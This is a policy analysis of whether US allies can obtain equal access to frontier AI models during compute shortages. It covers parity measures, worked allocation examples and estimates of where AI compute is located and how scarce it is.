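# Equal access to frontier AI models for allied nations when computing power is scarce

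## What equal access for allies would mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and the rest of the world buys access. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls those two countries producer states and all others dependent states. Until 2026, the companies sold to almost anyone who could pay, so few people asked whether US allies could count on the same access as American users.

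Allies can now lose access to frontier AI models because of a compute shortage or a US government order, and building more data centres would fix only the shortage. AI companies have run short of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power behind their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Fortune (2026) in April that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". The US government has also begun to decide who can use the strongest models. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep two of them from foreign nationals, which led the company to withdraw both from everyone for a time. By July the White House was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

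### How a frontier model reaches a foreign user

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer keeps copies of them in data centres, loaded into the memory of specialised chips. When a firm in Rotterdam uses the model, its software sends a request over the internet, and the chips work out a reply and send it back. Engineers call this inference, as opposed to training. The weights never leave the data centre, so the firm would lose the use of the model if the developer closed its account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, but the strongest models are closed.

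Developers measure the traffic in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. They charge per million tokens, with one price for input and another for output, and they limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. A customer who goes over the limit gets an error message and has to wait.

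According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, Anthropic by default runs a request at a data centre in whichever region has room, and customers who want processing only in the US pay 1.1 times the normal price. Anthropic's own service has no equivalent option for Europe or Asia, though cloud companies that resell Claude have their own regional prices.

### Why another user takes up chips

Unlike a word processor, which runs on the buyer's computer and costs its maker almost nothing to copy, a frontier model runs on the developer's chips every time anyone uses it. For each token of the reply, the chips read the model's active weights and the stored data of the conversation so far from memory. The speed of that memory therefore limits how many tokens a data centre can produce, which is why *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) measures the cost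 of inference in dollars per petabyte of data moved.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a formula for the number of chips a model needs:

$$n_{\text{gpu}} = \left\lceil \frac{2\delta}{V} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{D}{\phi \cdot \Delta T \cdot 3600} \right\rceil$$

The left-hand factor is the number of chips needed to hold one working copy of the model, where δ is the number of weights, each stored in two bytes, and V is the memory of one chip. The right-hand factor is the number of copies needed, where D is the work that users demand over ΔT hours and φ is the work one copy can do in a second. Both factors round up to whole numbers.

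A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Holding one copy requires 28 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. If one copy is just enough for American customers and allied customers double the demand, the developer needs a second copy, for a total of 56 chips.

The formula overstates the need because it leaves out batching, in which the chips read the weights once and produce tokens for many users together. Serving one more user in Rotterdam takes very little extra computing power as long as the batch has room, but a whole country's users will not fit in the spare room.

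A country also cannot stockpile inference the way it stores gas for the winter. Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that customers use up tokens at the moment of purchase and cannot store or resell them.

Anthropic's customers have seen directly how the supply of chips affects usage limits. In 2026 the company signed a deal for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 chips. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic was doubling its coding tool's five-hour limits on most paid plans. The company also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for individual subscribers.

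All this weakens the bargaining position that a large market usually has. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Cut Off* in May 2026 that Microsoft had every reason to want more licence holders, whereas an AI developer that is short of chips has to weigh each new country against its existing customers. Leicht calls access a zero-sum game, which is too strong for any period in which new data centres open but about right for a few hours of high demand. Falling prices help less than one might hope, because older capability becomes cheap while the newest stays expensive. Du found a 600-fold drop in price between GPT-3 in 2020 and a better Google model in 2025, but no steady decline among flagship models.

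### Five measures of parity

Access parity means that allied users get the same models as users in the producing country. An ally can do well on one aspect of "the same" and badly on another, so it helps to take five measures separately:

- Release date: allied users can start on the same day as American users.
- Capability and safeguards: they get the same version of the model, with the same filters on what it will answer.
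- Quantity: equivalent customers have the same usage limits and the same chance of an answer at busy hours.
- Price: they pay the same per token.
- Protection against withdrawal: nobody can cut them off more easily than an American user.

Release dates were clearly unequal in June 2026, when OpenAI confined the limited first release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Differences in safeguards are harder to spot, because two customers can use a model of the same name while one has a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI runs special access schemes for vetted security researchers, and some researchers are unsure what kind of access they have, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

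A Dutch firm and an Ohio firm on the same tier of Anthropic's service have equal access in some respects but not others. Anthropic's published prices and limits depend on the product and tier, not on nationality, so the Dutch firm has parity on price and, at least on paper, on quantity. It does not have parity on protection against withdrawal, because the US government has shown that it will order a developer to deny foreigners access.

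Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with an interview podcast, that the June withdrawal was compatible with access parity because no market had the model and the UK was no worse off than the US. That is correct on the other four measures. But the order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart. With better identity checks, American users would have kept their access under the same order.

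The measures also call for different remedies. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes between a supplier that keeps raising prices, one that throttles supply to free its chips for other uses, and one that cuts the customer off. Being able to switch vendors is a good remedy for price rises, but it does little against a cut-off if one government has authority over all the vendors.

Parity here means equal terms of access, which can still lead to very unequal use. A price that is trivial for a bank in New York may be too high for a small manufacturer in Portugal. AI safety researchers also use "model access parity" when discussing a different issue, the gap in access between laboratory staff and outside researchers.

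### Who would receive it

Government evaluators test models for dangers, ideally before release. The best known outside the US work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Their tests need little compute compared with the demand of a national market, but they want the most sensitive kind of access, which is early and sometimes without safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 ran closed American models with this kind of access. The obstacles evaluators face are mostly political. In October 2026 the White House reversed its decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

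Defenders of critical systems are the banks, hospitals, power companies and software makers that use a model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for them in April 2026, as a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It began with 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Including South Korean firms, for example, would require security vetting as well as chips. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the firms would have to meet standards, probably American ones, covering their networks and their ties to China. When Anthropic wanted to widen access to Mythos, the US government objected on grounds of both compute and security, according to Leicht's *Beware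 the Permanent Periphery*.

Ordinary firms and citizens are by far the largest group, and compute matters most for them. The security case for treating them differently from their American counterparts is also the weakest. Leicht reasons that if the US government is content to let any American company buy a model without serious checks, the model "can't be that bad" in the hands of a British one. This is mostly persuasive, though American police and courts can reach a customer in Ohio more easily than one in Leeds. Leicht therefore thinks allies could realistically win parity with the US commercial market, but parity for government contracts would be much harder to negotiate.

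### Who counts as an ally

There is no single list of US allies. NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, has 32 members, none in East Asia. The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group, consists of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, includes Japan but not South Korea or Australia. All three countries have defence treaties with the US, as do the Philippines and Thailand. Apart from the US, only Britain and Canada belong to all three groups.

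A US export rule of January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential access to AI chips and model weights, and allies in the tier below objected, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

| Country | NATO | Five Eyes | G7 | US defence treaty in Asia-Pacific | Top tier of the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
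| Canada | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Germany | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Poland | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Japan | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| South Korea | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Australia | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Philippines | no | no | no | yes | no |

A more recent candidate is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to the Brookings Institution.

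Access might be granted to particular companies rather than whole countries. At the G7 summit of June 2026, leaders discussed access for "trusted partners", which a diplomatic source said could be countries or companies, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A Japanese bank could then have access even if most of Japan did not. The June order was based on citizenship instead. RUSI notes that it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. An access guarantee would have to specify whether a French engineer in California is an allied user, and whether the Paris office of an American company is one.

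### Who wants parity, and why

Allied governments' most urgent reason for wanting equal access is defence against hacking. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU institutions openly demanded access to Mythos, and that only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country is badly placed if its attackers have frontier models and its defenders do not. They concede that the danger lies mostly ahead, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. The attacks they review relied on unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without a frontier model.

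Equal access could also affect competitiveness. Leicht notes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. The firms reportedly used it only to strengthen their defences, but Leicht expects the same lag in research or product development to compound. That depends on how often a second-best model is good enough. It surely is for drafting letters, but in financial trading or cyber conflict, one side's model works directly against the other's, so whether a model is good enough depends on how capable the rival's is. Leicht admits that the value of a few months' advantage is still unclear. If it turns out to be small, allies should care less about release dates and more about the quantity and price of access.

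The US has its own reasons to maintain its allies' access to frontier models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a country with frontier developers can use access to strengthen partnerships and win help enforcing export controls, but warns that it can also use access to coerce other countries. RUSI expects exclusion to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Chatham House advises middle powers to offer frontier companies some specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access.

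American developers would normally favor equal access for allies, since they want foreign customers. But while chips are scarce, losing a sale in Europe may cost them little, because an American customer is waiting for the same capacity.

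## The theoretical argument: dividing limited computing capacity

Leicht grants in *Cut Off* that a large foreign market still has some value to a developer short of chips. It offers customers to serve when capacity expands, demand that supports higher prices, and goodwill with another government. But the developer has to meet local rules, adapt its products and perhaps irritate Washington for customers it cannot fully serve. Leicht concludes that a large market's influence is "strongly diminished", though not reversed.

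A hypothetical example shows how large the loss of influence can be. Suppose home users want 90 units of capacity, allied users want 45, and the allies threaten to take all their business elsewhere. A developer with 135 units of capacity would lose 45 units of sales if they left. A developer with only 100 units would lose 10, because home users would still buy 90. If home demand rose to 100, that developer would lose no sales.

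Leicht's description of the division as "zero-sum" assumes that the 100 units are fixed, but the developer chooses that number. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and its own staff. Gan also calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If chips are divided in the same proportions as spending, a developer with 100 units for customers has at least 270 for other uses. Moving 13% of those 270 units to customers would cover the 35-unit shortfall.

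When a developer turns an ally away for lack of chips, the ally is competing with the developer's next training run as well as with American customers. The developer has good reason to protect that run, since customers will leave if a rival's next model is better. Some of the training chips may also be poorly suited to serving customers. Still, the shortage partly reflects the company's own priorities, and outsiders cannot easily verify it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that AI exporters, like oil exporters, can always pretend to face constraints that no contract covers.

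### The newest model need not get cheaper

According to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the cost of a fixed capability falls about 13-fold a year. Leicht points out that Mythos-level capability might therefore be very cheap next year, even if Mythos 2 is no cheaper than Mythos was.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that achieving a given benchmark score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the frontier models of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive. Newer models tend to be larger and produce far more tokens per problem, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

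For a time, the newest capability also has no cheaper version. The American evaluation group METR (2026) points out that if a model can't reach a given score, no amount of spending will be enough. An allied bank that needs a capability on the day it first appears has one or two possible suppliers, whatever happens to the price later.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it plausible that the cost of peak performance has been growing exponentially. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers a related argument of Ord's by noting how quickly the cost of a given capability falls. Both can be right, since the cost of a given capability can fall while the cost of peak performance rises. Ord adds that AI may still be good value as costs rise. If AI agents complete tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they cost the same as before relative to a human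 worker. That is reassuring for a buyer with money, but each of those tasks also takes more chip time unless chips and software improve just as fast.

### Three ways to divide 100 units

The same developer, with capacity of 100, faces home demand of 90 and allied demand of 45. Total demand is 135, so the developer cannot meet all of it. It could give everyone the same fraction of what they want, serve home users first, or set aside a fixed reserve for allies. The table also shows what happens if home demand rises by 10%, to 99.

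| Rule | Home users, at first | Allies, at first | Home users, after the rise | Allies, after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sharing | 67 units (74%) | 33 units (74%) | 69 units (69%) | 31 units (69%) |
| Home users first | 90 units (100%) | 10 units (22%) | 99 units (100%) | 1 unit (2%) |
| 20 units reserved for allies | 80 units (89%) | 20 units (44%) | 80 units (81%) | 20 units (44%) |

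Under the home-first rule, a modest change in American demand takes away nine-tenths of the allies' supply. If K is capacity, H is home demand and A is what remains for allies, then A = K − H, and

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = -\frac{H}{K-H} \cdot \frac{\Delta H}{H}$$

With home demand (H) at 90 and capacity (K) at 100, the multiplier is 9, so a 1% rise in home demand cuts allies' supply by 9%. If home demand were 95, the multiplier would be 19. With home demand at 90, a fault that removes 5% of capacity would halve allies' supply.

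Whoever is served last bears all the variation in supply, including increases. Under the home-first rule, a new data centre that adds 10 units would double the allies' supply, while home users would gain nothing because they already have all they want. Allied governments therefore have an unusually strong interest in American data centres opening on time.

A reserve moves the variation onto home users. When their demand rises by 9 units, they get no extra capacity, because they cannot use the 20 reserved units. The allies' share is certain but smaller, since proportional sharing would have given them 33 units. Home demand would have to double, to 180, before proportional sharing gave the allies less than 20.

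Doubling is plausible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company planned for roughly 10-fold growth in early 2026 and got 80-fold on an annualised basis, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that developers often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be. The 10% in the table is very small compared with swings of that size.

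Proportional sharing has its own weakness because someone has to measure demand. If allies could report their own demand, they could ask for 90 units instead of 45 and receive 50, and home users would soon inflate their requests too. A developer could use last quarter's consumption instead, but that would favour early adopters of AI and lock in a low share for any country whose firms were slow to start.

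### When price decides

A developer can also avoid choosing between customers by raising its price until total demand falls to 100 units. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes price rises as the first option, and sometimes the only one, when demand exceeds what the infrastructure can supply.

Home and allied users probably respond differently to price. If they responded in the same way, each group would end up with 74% of its original demand, as under proportional sharing. Suppose instead that a 1% price rise cuts home demand by 0.5% and allied demand by 1%. The price then has to rise by about 58%. Home users buy 72 units, or 80% of what they originally wanted, and allies buy 28, or 63%. Allies get a smaller share of what they wanted even though everyone pays the same price and nobody has discriminated against them.

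The research group Forethought says that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as US companies. In the example, allies would have those terms and still lose a larger share of their use.

Willingness to pay depends more on the type of use than on nationality, so a German carmaker would outbid a student in Ohio. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers and small teams as the most sensitive to price, followed by consumer chat services, business software, and finally systems that need constant real-time answers, such as those in medical diagnosis or industrial robots. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, similarly found that businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices while hobbyists move to cheaper models.

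Allies lose out as a group only if their users earn less from each token. Leicht bets that they do, because European businesses struggle to generate software revenue and many governments are not used to million-dollar AI subscriptions. I expect this to hold more for software start-ups than for banks or manufacturers, but nobody has measured it by country.

Allied governments could subsidise their users until they bought all 45 units again. But with capacity fixed, home users would have to give up 35 units, and on the same assumptions the price would have to rise to about 2.7 times the original before they did. Much of the subsidy would go to the developer as extra profit.

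### Protecting a power grid and supplying an economy

An ally needs far less computing capacity if it wants the model only for a few critical uses. Under narrow parity, the defenders of an allied country's power grid, hospitals and banks get the same access as their American counterparts. Economy-wide parity would extend this access to every firm and citizen.

Suppose the defenders need 1 of the 45 units that allies want. If a developer reserved that unit, home users would lose nothing until their demand passed 99 units, and never more than 1% of the developer's capacity after that. Treating the whole allied economy equally, by sharing capacity in proportion to demand, would give home users 23 fewer units than the home-first rule. Meeting allied demand in full would give them 35 fewer, leaving them with 61% of what they want.

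The single unit is a guess, and security work can use a lot of computing power. In a draft it published by accident, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model", according to The Information. Searching a large code base for flaws may take many attempts, and defenders everywhere will want to start on the day a new model comes out. But the number of grid operators is limited, and each would have to use an extraordinary amount of computing power for their combined demand to rival that of a national economy.

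A shortage of chips is therefore a weak reason to refuse access to a few dozen foreign defenders. US officials objected to wider access to Mythos on grounds of both compute and security. The security objection should have counted for more than the compute objection, unless the officials had figures showing very high use per organisation.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes between futures in which AI matters mainly for military power and those in which it matters mainly for economic growth. In a military future, great powers can lock down their systems without losing much. In an economic future, a lead is valuable only if the technology spreads through the economy, and ideally to allies. Combined with the arithmetic above, this means the US has the strongest motive to refuse access in a military future, when allies need only a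 little capacity, and a motive to share in an economic future, when they need a great deal.

### More supply, foreign revenue and time zones

High prices attract new supply, as economists would expect, but slowly. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for building a big data centre. In April 2026 the head of a cloud company said that all the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew. High prices this winter will bring chips into service in 2028, too late for a hospital that needs the model now.

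Even then, growth helps allies under a home-first rule only if capacity grows faster than American demand. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). If capacity, home demand and allied demand all quadrupled, allies would get 40 of the 180 units they wanted, which is still 22%. If home demand grew 4.5-fold while capacity quadrupled, they would get nothing. Cheaper tokens can also increase demand. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, compare this to James Watt's steam engine, which used coal more efficiently but led England to burn more of it, because coal became worth using in new industries.

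The companies' need for foreign revenue is a stronger reply. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations. It is hard to see how they could reach that without Europe and Japan. Peterson also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has to pay for about 80% of its infrastructure commitments whether or not it uses the capacity, which gives it reason to worry about a year in which chips stand idle.

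This gives allies some bargaining power, mainly while the developer is deciding whether to order chips for 2028, because a promise to buy reduces its risk. They have little to offer during a shortage, when the developer can sell everything at home. Peterson notes that many large customers reportedly lack long-term contracts. However, a commercial promise would not bind the US government, which loses no revenue directly if it orders a developer to serve Americans first.

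Time zones help some allies more than others. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026), from the newsletter LongYield, reports that in late March 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. Those hours are the afternoon and early evening in Berlin, but 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Tokyo and Seoul. If home demand fell from 90 units to 45 during the American night, a developer could meet all 45 units of Asian demand even while putting Americans first. European firms would have better access in the morning than in the afternoon.

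The gap in demand for computing between day and night may narrow, because AI agents can work while their owners sleep. A developer that can use the same chips for research and for serving customers can also move research to the hours when customer demand is low. Japanese users working during the American night would then compete for chips with training runs instead of with American office workers.

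### When an older model is good enough

Perhaps allies don't need the newest model. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by months, according to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up*. The cost of an ability that has just reached the frontier also falls by about 66% a quarter, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), which reports on the Epoch AI study.

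In the worked example, the home-first rule leaves allies with 10 units of capacity for work that takes 45 units on the newest model, so they might have to wait until that work needs 4.5 times less capacity. If chip use fell as fast as that price, the wait would be about 4 months. But prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and competition reduces profits, and neither helps an existing chip do more work. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a 3-fold improvement a year to better algorithms alone, and at that rate the wait would be about 16 months.

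Both figures hold only if allied users keep doing the same work, which they probably won't. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. The two figures also depend on the 10 units still being available, and a 10% rise in home demand would remove nine of them.

Whether the wait does harm depends on the task. Some work has a fixed standard. Once a model can translate a machine manual accurately, for example, a better model adds little. As old models improve, more of this work becomes cheap for everyone. In a contest, the standard depends on how good the rival's AI is, as Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*.

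Leicht extends this argument from trading and cyber conflict to public administration. Governments with weaker AI could be overwhelmed by regulatory filings, legal challenges and automated messages written by stronger AI. I find this less convincing than the cyber case. An older model can sort and summarise large numbers of filings, and an agency can change its deadlines or charge fees, options that the defenders of a network under attack don't have. The problem would be serious if the filings were designed to mislead the agency's model.

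Ordinary business falls between the two. A Danish furniture maker competes with American ones, but its sales depend on design, wages and shipping as well as on AI. A six-month lag in access to new models would matter if AI determined most of the difference in cost between firms, but hardly at all if it saved each firm 2%. So "good enough" is best read as a claim about how much of an economy consists of contests between models. If little of it does, narrow access to frontier models and wide access to older ones would give an ally most of what it needs. Otherwise, allies have to compete with everyone else for capacity on the newest models.

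### The numbers that would decide it

In the worked example, the home-first rule does allies no harm until home demand passes 55 units. Between 55 and 100, they lose one unit for each unit that home users add, and beyond 100 they get nothing. The harm can therefore range from none to a complete loss of access, and estimating it requires hourly data on capacity and on demand in each region. It also requires evidence on how users in different countries respond to price, how much compute defenders use, and whether developers actually put home users first.

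## Measurements of how scarce computing power is and where it is located

AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, let alone how heavily they use them from hour to hour. Most public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

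H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory speed often limits how many tokens a chip can produce, so Epoch AI has started a separate index for inference. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100-equivalents therefore understate how fast the capacity to serve users has grown.

### National shares

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15% (GPU clusters are large groups of AI chips working together). *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union's share below 5%. The 2025 estimate relied on a list of known clusters that covered only 10–20% of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little.

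In October 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate of where computing power is located, based on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade data show where the chips go next, as the Taiwanese site Yam News explains. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of all compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's share, including chips made in China, at about 10%. The US received 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031.

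| Estimate | Unit | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | Chip performance | about 75% | 15% | under 5% (EU) |
| All chips delivered since 2022 | Chip performance | 72% | about 10% | – |
| Chips delivered January–June 2026 | Chip performance | 78% | – | – |
| Forecast for 2031 | Gigawatts of power | about 69% | about 15% | about 5% |

The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% comes from a change of method and does not show an actual decline. China's share also depends on the unit used. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Smuggling makes the share more uncertain. Epoch thinks smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

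The EU has about 5.5% of the world's population and a similar share of its compute. The US has about 4% of the population. To keep a 5% share of compute, Europe would need 21 gigawatts by 2031, which is 11 times what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Location, ownership and use

A data centre in Frankfurt might belong to Microsoft and run OpenAI's models for customers in Spain. Epoch would count the centre's chips under Germany in its customs data, under Microsoft in its ownership data, and under OpenAI in its data on use.

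Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the compute that five American developers used in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

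| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how much of each company's compute goes to its AI laboratory.

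None of these measures shows who controls a data centre, meaning who can decide whom it serves. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain firms have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither hosting a firm's headquarters nor hosting its operations is enough to give a government control.

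The German government could tax the Frankfurt data centre or cut off its electricity. It could also seize the chips, but it would have no right to the model and probably no working copy of it. It could not make OpenAI serve German customers first without a new law or a contract. The US government can give orders to both Microsoft and OpenAI, though it has no authority over the building.

A developer can lose access to rented chips at short notice. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. If Anthropic relied on those chips to give an ally a promised five years of access and SpaceX ended the agreement, Anthropic would have to find other chips within three months to keep its promise.

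### A shortage at the frontier, not everywhere

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, depending on how long buyers took to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

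The rest serves smaller AI companies, open-weight models and older kinds of AI. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram (about half of its compute, according to outside estimates from mid-2025). A frontier developer that runs short could therefore rent chips elsewhere if it outbid their current users.

Rental prices reflect the bidding for computing power. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. This is unusual because newer chips normally offer about 30% more computing per dollar each year, which should make older chips cheaper to rent. Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the increase.

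This spare capacity could disappear within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, after which they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

### Usage limits and emergency deals

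An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says a developer that runs short of computing power can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and probably more expensive capacity elsewhere. Anthropic tightened its peak-hour usage limits in March 2026 and then bought more capacity. In April it expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google and added a third supplier, CoreWeave, and in May it made a deal with SpaceX. The SpaceX deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and Epoch suspects that the price includes a large premium.

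Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, according to a November filing reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which the company said cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones. Some of the suppliers were small cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale, so an allied country's data-centre industry was helping to relieve an American developer's shortage of computing power.

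Anthropic's spending on compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter. If it had stayed at 48%, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less. That difference is only a rough indication of how much scarcity raised costs, because Anthropic may also have done more training.

The filing also contains evidence against a severe shortage. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term compute, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the company also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. A company that had to turn away large numbers of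 customers would have little reason to cut prices. Revenue still grew 47% in three months, to $17 billion, so Anthropic evidently found most of the chips it needed, at a high price.

The evidence that customers went unserved is therefore stronger for spring 2026 than for autumn. Much of it also comes from one company, Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion between January and March. Few suppliers in any industry could have kept up with that growth.

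Anthropic clearly expects to need far more computing power. It has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of spending on compute, it would take more than 22 years to spend that much. Much of the capacity does not exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. The company plans to replace its short-term compute with data centres for its use alone. If those open on time, more computing power will be available to allies.

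### Power, memory and new supply

Data centres also need electricity, and Anthropic has signed some power contracts for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, which makes sense if power is harder to replace than chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 they drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

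Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain in the supply chain for AI chips, whose main inputs are memory, advanced processor manufacturing and packaging. A shortage of memory alone can limit a country's AI chip production. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

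An ally with plenty of land and electricity can ease the power shortage but not the chip shortage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A new data centre in Sweden would therefore need chips from the same factories as one in Texas.

But supply is growing very fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Axios concluded in April that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years.

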